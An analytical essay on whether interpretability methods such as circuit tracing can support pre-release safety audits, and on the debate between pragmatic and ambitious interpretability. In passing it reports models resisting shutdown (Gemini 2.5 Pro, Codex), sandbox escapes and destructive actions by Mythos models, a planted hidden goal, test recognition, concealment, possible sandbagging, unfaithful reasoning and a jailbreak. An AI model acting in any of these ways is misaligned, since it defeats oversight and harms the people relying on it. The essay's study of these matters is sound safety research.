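An experiment that Anthropic mentions in the same article comes closer to an audit. Researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of appeasing the biases of reward models (auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training). The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for appeasing the biases. This is good evidence that internal analysis can uncover something that doesn't show in a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because someone had planted a goal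 in this one, so there was certain to be something to find. An auditor would also need to know how many suspicious-looking features turn up in a harmless model.

### Rare triggers and long contexts

In the linebreaking study, the researchers used what they knew about the counting heads to find a rare trigger, the "@@" illusion. This is encouraging for audits, because auditors who understood refusal equally well could look for inputs that draw the relevant heads' attention away from a dangerous request.

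However, that search started from git diffs, where "@@" is common. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, a large collection of ordinary text may not contain that phrase, and the heads would look normal throughout.

Length is a separate problem. Anthropic estimates that a circuit takes a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, but the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands. If reading time grew in proportion to length, a graph that takes 1 to 2 hours to read for 50 words would take 60 to 120 hours for 3,000. The actual time could be lower, since much of a long text doesn't affect any one output, or higher, since each new word can influence everything after it. Linebreaking avoids the problem because a few earlier lines are enough to work out the line width.

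Newer models also do work that spans many prompts. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2 to handle long-running projects and coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at a time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A harmful action in such a project could result from messages among many agents, and a graph of one agent's last step would show only how that agent reacted to the messages it had received.

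### Claiming that something is absent

Ordinary testing can support a claim of absence only up to a point. Suppose a model behaves badly on a share $p$ of requests, and testers try $N$ requests drawn at random from the ones it will receive. The chance that they see nothing wrong is $(1-p)^N$. For this chance to be no more than 5%, they need

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

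To rule out a failure that occurs once in a million requests, auditors would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange before release.

Internal analysis could in principle do better. If researchers knew every computation in a model that could lead to a certain action, they would not have to wait for the action to occur. But nobody claims to have such a full account of a production model. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. A graph without any features for deception is weak evidence that the model is not deceiving anyone, because the relevant computation could be in the part that the graph leaves out.

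Searching a list of labeled features has a similar weakness, because automatic labels can miss what a feature does, as T-Tech found with the counting features in open models.

The ablation in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports a limited claim, that the model had no second, complete copy of the character count for later layers to use instead. With such a copy, removing the first would not have damaged its newline predictions so much. But when removing a component has little effect, that component may still contribute to the behavior. In the largest models that Pandey studied, switching off the heads linked to flattery did not reliably change the behavior, possibly because other heads could take over. An auditor who removes a suspicious component and then sees no misbehavior has shown only that the model did not misbehave on those tests.

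### Finishing before release

The linebreaking study came out a year after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers were not trying to meet a release date, but a safety audit finished that late could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

The time between releases is now much shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, is dated 22 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next major models 48 days later, on 9 November. Anthropic had released Haiku 5.5 in between. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, told reporters that "pacing is not like pausing" and that the company had tested the latest models for longer and with more kinds of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times.

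A rough calculation shows how much tracing would fit into seven weeks. It uses the following assumptions, of which only the hours per graph have any basis in published estimates:

- The auditors want to check 50 behaviors, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes.
- They check each behavior in 10 situations, such as casual chat, programming work or a conversation in another language.
- They want 5 useful graphs for each behavior in each situation.
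- A useful graph takes 4 to 8 hours, the earlier estimate for short prompts when one in four gives insight and failures take as long as successes.
- One person works 40 hours a week, or 280 hours in seven weeks.
- Nothing learned about one behavior saves time on another, and nobody spends time on causal tests.

With $B$ behaviors, $S$ situations, $n$ graphs for each combination and $h$ hours per graph, the total is

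$$H=B\times S\times n\times h=50\times 10\times 5\times h=2{,}500\,h,$$

which is 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Some failures may also need two conditions at once, such as a programming task in another language. Ten situations form 45 pairs, so checking every pair takes 4.5 times as long.

| What the auditors check | Useful graphs | Hours of reading | People needed for seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 behavior, 10 situations | 50 | 200 to 400 | 1 or 2 |
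| 50 behaviors, 10 situations | 2,500 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 36 to 71 |
| 50 behaviors, 45 pairs of situations | 11,250 | 45,000 to 90,000 | 161 to 321 |

The last assumption leaves out that models reuse some components, which might make later behaviors faster to trace, and that causal tests would add time. If reuse cut the reading time in half, the second row would still require 18 to 36 people, and their work would produce only traces, not mechanisms.

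Automation changes the numbers greatly. If one graph in four is useful, the second row requires 10,000 graphs. Labeling them would cost about $6,000 at the $0.60 that Patel and colleagues report for a dense graph from a small open model. Checking each one by hand for 10 minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or seven weeks of work for six people. A large company could easily do this, if 10 minutes is enough to tell a correct explanation from a merely recognizable one.

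### Explaining a failure that testers had already found

The published work closest to such an audit covers single failures in small open models. Arora and colleagues tried ADAG, their program for grouping neurons by influence, on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about earlier answers and has lost track of which pill to take next. Chowdhury and colleagues had found the prompt with an automated search and tested 150 variations of it. The rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5% across the variations.

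ADAG traced every variation at the last token before the model's reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched off each group or doubled its activity on the original prompt, generating 50 replies for each change. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent. Without these changes, 28% of the replies were harmful. The table shows the five groups for which the researchers report results. A positive correlation means the group tended to have more influence in variations that produced more harmful advice.

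| Label of the group | Neurons | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

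The first two groups make sense. One responds to the word "pills" and apparently steers the model toward a safe answer, so switching it off makes harmful advice much more common. The other responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the earlier advice, and has the opposite effect. These two groups contain only 36 neurons, which narrows down the cause considerably.

For the other three groups, the label or the correlation was misleading. The "medication safety deflection" group should prevent harmful advice, judging by both, but switching it off eliminated harmful advice. The "urgent medication reminders" group shows the same mismatch between correlation and effect. Arora and colleagues think this group mainly helps the model follow instructions, so without it the model may not be answering the question. Switching off the "unsafe pill advice framing" group made harmful advice more common,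 despite its label. An auditor who relied on the labels would have predicted the wrong direction for two of the five groups.

The measurements are also rough. With 50 replies, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, by the same formula as before. Switching off the "pills" group made 21% of the replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a rate of 5.5% for the original prompt, while Arora and colleagues got 28% using a different model and different instructions for judging the replies. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured rate as much as some of the interventions do.

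Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave their agent a task that sounds more like an audit, asking it to find a feature for hazardous content, with explosives as the topic. The agent compared a small set of sensitive prompts with similar harmless ones, looked for features that separated the two, and favored those that still separated them after small changes in wording. The researchers then strongly suppressed the agent's best direction in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google.

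Suppressing the direction made the model less likely to refuse one sensitive request. The model still followed harmless instructions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request, so the suppression had not disabled refusals in general. This suggests that the direction contributes to refusals on that topic. But the demonstration used a single target prompt, and the user had to name the topic first. The agent also needs prompts already sorted into groups, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without such labels to future work.

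### Internal analysis of Anthropic's newest models

Companies have better access to their own models than outside researchers do, and Anthropic uses that access in its safety assessments. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

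This finding would be valuable to an auditor, because the actions alone don't show whether the model made a mistake or represented what it was doing as forbidden. A feature or probe for transgression that is active during the action would be enough to suggest the latter, even without an explanation of how the model identifies an action as forbidden or why this fails to stop it. The equivalent in linebreaking would be finding the character count without finding the boundary heads that use it.

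"Aware" is also a strong word for such evidence. A feature for transgression might be active because the text mentions a rule, even if the model doesn't connect that rule with its own action. Comparing cases where the same action is allowed, or where someone else breaks the rule, would help separate these possibilities.

Anthropic's overall judgment depends on much more than analysis of model internals. In the card for Opus 5.5, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. In the earlier card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it had become more uncertain because of behavioral evidence, namely recent disclosures about what models had done in cybersecurity evaluations.

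Tests of behavior can also cover far more cases than tracing can. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. At an estimated 4 to 8 hours per useful graph, obtaining one for every scenario would take at least 7,200 hours, and these tasks are probably much longer than the prompts behind that estimate.

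The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is hard to interpret. The 5.2 models may have become less willing to escape, or better at recognizing a test. They more often said they suspected a test than Anthropic's other recent models did, and the company acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the company's sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

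An auditor could investigate this by steering the model to suppress its internal representation of being tested, a technique Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checking whether escapes become more common. This is more promising than running more scenarios of the same kind, which can't settle the question because the model might recognize those too. The auditor would need a direction that reliably represents being tested, but not an explanation of how the model recognizes a test. The auditor would also need to compare the results with steering along other directions, because strong steering can disrupt a model's behavior in general, as the incoherent replies in the ADAG experiment show.

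Anthropic also uses a test of ability to support one of its claims about Mythos 5.2. In the system card, as quoted in Macedonian translation by Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, especially when its reasoning is hidden from oversight. Anthropic argues that the model's scores on new tests of covert action are still low enough to support claims that rely on detecting harmful actions in high-stakes situations. This argument doesn't require knowing how the model would hide something, but it holds only if the model performs as well as it can on the tests, and a model could have an incentive to underperform when it detects signs of a test.

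The final decision also requires judging how much evidence is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but he complains that Anthropic's decisions about its risk categories ultimately depend on impressions. On biological threats, he wants the company to state what score would have changed its decision. Internal evidence raises the same problem. If a feature for transgression is active in 2% of tasks, someone has to decide whether that should delay a release, and the decision is more credible if they set the limit before seeing the result.

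### When part of an explanation is enough

A single trace can disprove a reassuring general claim about a model, though it can't establish that the model is safe. Suppose a company claims that its model's written reasoning always reflects how it reached the answer. Anthropic found a counterexample when it gave Claude a hard math problem with a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it, then presented the result as ordinary reasoning. One clear case refutes the claim but doesn't show how often this happens.

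A related case is less conclusive. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed the calculation. The case with the hint is stronger because they found the backward path.

A partial explanation can also tell testers where to look for a known problem, such as language models inventing facts. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. When the researchers artificially activated those features for Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, it consistently claimed that he plays chess. The same thing can happen naturally if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Testers can therefore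 collect such names and measure the error rate with ordinary prompts, without knowing how the model recognizes a name.

The medical advice case could work the same way. Testers had found the failure, and ADAG pointed to "ridiculous" as part of the cause. With little effort, a developer could add or remove that word in hundreds of other medical prompts and count the harmful replies. If the word made a difference only in the original prompt, the explanation would be too narrow to guide a fix.

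Such partial explanations are less useful when a fix has to work in every case. Anthropic studied a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that tricked Claude into spelling out "BOMB" and starting to give instructions. Features that promote correct grammar and consistency helped keep the answer going, and Claude refused only after finishing a sentence. A developer could train the model to break off mid-sentence. That might limit the damage from this jailbreak, but it wouldn't help against one that prevents the model from recognizing the request as dangerous.

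## The dispute over deep case studies

Researchers may not need a deeper explanation if a partial one is often enough to guide testers. In December 2025, six weeks after the linebreaking study appeared, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, and measures its progress on them.

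The two groups are closer than their dispute suggests. Google DeepMind thanks three of the linebreaking study's seven authors, Gurnee, Ameisen and Batson, for feedback on drafts. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his field sometimes seems to be inventing "the biology of neural networks". Gurnee and colleagues likewise end their paper with "A Call for Biology". The two groups disagree mainly about which behaviors deserve a deep case study, and how long a researcher should continue without a useful result.

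### What one behavior can teach

Gurnee and colleagues recommend starting with a specific task that a model does well, studying it from several angles, inventing methods for whatever remains unclear, and simplifying the explanation as far as possible. They argue that studying a concrete behavior gives researchers fast feedback, exposes weak methods and sharpens their concepts.

Their own results support this. A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly, so researchers surveying a thousand quantities with one probe each would have counted this one as a success and investigated no further. The idea that the model stores the count along a straight line fails only when someone asks how an attention head could use such a line to detect that the count is approaching the width.

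The additional boundary heads are an example of fast feedback. A head's output is a weighted combination of what it reads, so one head can't produce a curve that bends more than its inputs do. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers reasoned that others had to supply the missing curvature, and found them. If they had found none, that would have counted against the geometric explanation.

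The study also tested whether a larger sparse dictionary would keep cutting a curve into finer pieces, using up features without adding information, as other researchers had suggested it might. On the count curve, dictionaries of different sizes produced nearly the same pieces. One curve in one model can't settle the general question, but it gave the researchers a case on which to test it.

These examples show that a case study can improve methods, but not that it does so faster than other work. Nobody has given a comparable team the same amount of time for a different kind of project.

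### Measurable tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind argues that researchers fool themselves easily and need an outside check. It says each project should have a "North Star" (an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well) and a proxy task (a test on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal). If the North Star is finding hidden aims in future systems, a suitable proxy task is to train a model with a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it.

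The argument comes partly from the team's experience. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse dictionaries, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from few features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried to use the dictionaries. It had expected classifiers built from a few dictionary features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simple probes and steering worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

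The team therefore tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

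Nanda's favorite example is the steering that kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing when it was being tested. The steering needed only one pair of prompts. He told his audience that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for that problem.

Google DeepMind also doubts that complete explanations are within reach. Dictionaries still leave large errors, models compensate when researchers remove a component, and modern systems work through long chains of reasoning and actions. The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The linebreaking study fits this picture fairly well. It found a clear mechanism for comparing the count with the width, but could not identify how the model handles punctuation and multi-token words.

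### Linebreaking under the pragmatic rules

A linebreaking project would probably fail Google DeepMind's first test, which is whether the project's goal matters for safety. The team prefers settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception. It holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because their quirks may not generalize. That objection doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a production model, but counting characters is not an obvious step toward anything a safety team needs.

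The best defense of the study under these rules is that it tests methods. Google DeepMind itself believes that work on models far from future systems contributes mainly by showing which methods are reliable. Such a study should compare its method with simpler ones, and Gurnee and colleagues did so informally. Probes and patching worked for them only after they had used features to find the right quantities. This matches Google DeepMind's own finding that dictionaries help with discovery, while simpler tools work better for a known concept. A stronger comparison would give two teams the same number of hours but provide attribution graphs to only one.

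The time limit is harder to apply because the study's duration is unknown. Google DeepMind aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. A team that still has no proxy task by then should extend the period at most once. The failed attempt with probes could have used up the first two weeks. The rules would still have let the researchers try another approach to the same problem, such as computing a graph. They would have found it harder to justify the later work on how the early heads divide up the counting and why the curve ripples.

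The study would easily pass the final check. Google DeepMind accepts any prediction of a specific intervention's effect, including predictions about inputs designed to exploit a model's mechanism, and wants the result stated in terms of behavior. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt the counting heads, and inserting it changed the probability of a newline.

The rules also let researchers in an exploratory project follow whatever interests them for a fixed period and look for a proxy task afterward. Google DeepMind describes an Anthropic project, supervised by Jack Lindsey, that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that led to concrete tests, such as whether keeping the model at one end of that direction makes it harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective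 tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way.

Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because the team has good judgment and early access to new models, in which almost any investigation may find something. Gurnee and colleagues work at the same company as Lindsey's team, but they studied a year-old model and a behavior that even tiny models can learn, so early access is a weaker justification for their project.

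*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind, objects to the scoring itself. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work and then have to compete with methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are those that beat the benchmark, whether or not they produced any understanding. For example, if the task were only to predict where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line, anyone could run the model and read the answer, and an explanation of the boundary heads would add nothing. The objection is weaker when the task requires understanding, as when researchers have to design an input that makes the model fail in a particular way.

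### A task that any text editor can do

A detailed account of how a language model wraps lines is useful because line wrapping has a known answer, which lets researchers check the explanation. The account can still seem pointless, since software solved line wrapping long ago and nobody needed the study to do it better.

In the aluminum prompt, the line width is about 50 characters and the next word needs 9, including the space before it. If the explanation is right, changing the model's internal count from 42 to 41 should make the word just fit, since $41+9=50$. With a final period the word needs 10 characters, so the count would have to be 40. The model's estimates are imprecise, so the switch from a newline to "aluminum" need not be sharp, but the researchers know roughly where it should happen. If the model switched at 20 instead, their explanation would be missing something. Nobody can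 similarly specify how harmful a request has to be before a model should start refusing it.

Researchers can't identify the model's mechanism from the right output alone, however, because many procedures could put newlines in the right places. A script that wraps text can only help them label the internal quantities and rule out explanations that predict the wrong behavior. To grade an explanation directly, they need models whose mechanisms they designed themselves, such as the small transformers on which Khan and colleagues tested their agent.

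A better objection is that success on a checkable task may not carry over to behaviors that researchers can't check. Linebreaking is still useful for rejecting methods, because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on deception. If a method succeeds, researchers still need to test it on harder cases.

### Breakthroughs without a plan

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a reader named Richard objected to asking researchers in advance for a theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to the desired result. He argued that they can almost never give one for the biggest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and Richard thinks that considering only plans likely to work within ten years would have made their discoveries less likely.

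Rohin Shah, whose ideas had influenced the team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Another participant agreed. He or she did not expect anything to "solve" the problem of making AI safe, but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. Richard later clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He said he had more confidence in research that tries to do something principled, and called mechanistic interpretability one of the few areas of AI safety that seem robustly good.

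Newton and Darwin are a selected sample, since we mostly forget the curious people whose work led nowhere. Their success shows that requiring a plan would sometimes exclude great work, but not how often undirected research succeeds. Google DeepMind concedes that such research may produce more of the biggest discoveries and wants some of the field to pursue it. Its claim is about what the next researcher should choose, because it believes too many already prefer curiosity-driven work for the enjoyment. It admits that it can't easily tell whether too many people work on complete reverse-engineering in particular.

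David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, uses a different example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He recalls that Venetian glassmakers were making lenses for spectacles when Galileo ground his own and built a telescope. The Venetian senate valued it for spotting distant ships. Galileo also pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

A reader pointed out that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added to the essay that some questions are more important than others. This brings him closer to the view of Google DeepMind, which also wants curiosity-driven research to start in a promising area. But Bau values an answer to "what does it mean, to think?" for its own sake, and proxy tasks can't show whether that is a good reason to do research.

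By Bau's standard, linebreaking is worth studying if it reveals something general about how networks represent and compare quantities. Where a newline falls matters little in itself, just as the exact position of one of Jupiter's moons would matter little without the debate about whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

### Knowledge that outlasts one model

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defense of the goal DeepMind had abandoned. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each printout gives a little information but the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer several mistaken assumptions at once. The linebreaking researchers similarly corrected several of their guesses at once when they saw their first graph.

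Gao's second argument is that future systems may look very different from current models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who understands why it works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. For example, knowing that the counting heads start from the last newline suggests that other delimiters could disrupt their count, which ordinary tests of wrapped prose would not have suggested.

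Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. This test is demanding, and Gao writes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strongest measures devised so far. Gurnee and colleagues' more modest ablations show that linebreaking needs the count, but not that the components they describe would be enough without the rest of the model.

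As evidence of progress, Gao cites the circuit that researchers found in 2022 for choosing the right name in a sentence. It involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often after only a day's work. But the team did this in new models that it had trained to have few connections. Gao thinks the techniques could extend to existing models, but the comparison doesn't show that a behavior of Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a day to explain.

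One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a model, because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of that in mind. Even answering one question completely would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for an answer that is only more reliable than a simple test. The unanswered questions about linebreaking support the commenter's doubt about full understanding, since linebreaking is much simpler than most behaviors.

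Another commenter thought deeper understanding was still worth pursuing, because simple signals may stop working once developers rely on them. If a company trains a model until a deception probe stops flagging it, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. If the company understood the cause of the deception, it might be able to correct it directly, and that might be harder for the model to evade. Nobody has yet demonstrated this advantage on a production model.

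### Whether findings add up

Much of the dispute depends on whether explaining one behavior makes the next easier to explain. Gao expects researchers to find recurring motifs and use them to work faster. Google DeepMind expects most specific findings about current models to have little direct use later, though the methods may remain useful.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the first case study takes $H$ hours and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. The total for $n$ behaviors is

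$$H\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})=H\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

Suppose the first case study takes $H$ hours and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. If nothing carries over between studies, $r=1$ and 50 behaviors take $50H$. If each study takes 2% less time than the last, the total falls to about $32H$, and if each takes 10% less, it falls to about $10H$. Nobody has published the hours for a series of case studies, so $r$ is unknown. It could exceed 1 if researchers start with the easiest behaviors.

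The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Gurnee and Ameisen followed their own advice in their study with Dunefsky, which found similar curves in a different model and task. This suggests that the earlier findings helped them. But a familiar shape can mislead, because Feucht and colleagues studied a circle of months that Llama-3.1-8B does not use when adding. Recording how long each new case takes would be more informative than counting shared shapes or components again.

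### Automation and the time available

If AI systems could soon do deep case studies easily, the effort spent on the first ones would matter much less. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that agents would have sped up their work, and Google DeepMind lists teaching agents to do interpretability as a promising research area.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to Nanda and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant to understand another model. In one version, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to predict the model's behavior and answer people's questions. More data and computing power should make the assistant better, and people can inspect the list. The essay argues that the assistant has an incentive to understand the model completely and presumably would with enough training.

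That last step is doubtful because an assistant trained to predict outputs could do well on wrapped text by detecting a late feature that already signals a newline, without learning how the boundary heads compare the count with the width. The essay also suggests training the assistant to predict the effects of interventions, which would make this shortcut less useful if the interventions affect the earlier steps.

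The prospect of automation doesn't clearly favor either side. It is a reason to postpone laborious manual studies, because agents may soon do them with less effort. But someone has to check the agents, and a behavior that people have already explained in detail is a good test, as long as the agents didn't learn the published explanation during training. A few deep studies could therefore be valuable even if most future ones are automated.

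The remaining disagreement is about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to AGI arriving in two to five. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools, but leaves open whether they will finish before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. One of Gao's defenders would call a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

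If a ten-year program has a 60% chance of finishing too late to matter, its results would have to be worth 2.5 times as much as those of a quick project with the same cost and chance of technical success to be an equally good investment. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years would discount the program much less. Google DeepMind would prefer short feedback loops even then, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of smaller, testable steps. Gurnee and colleagues also want fast feedback, but they would accept a clear answer about how a model counts characters as one of those steps.
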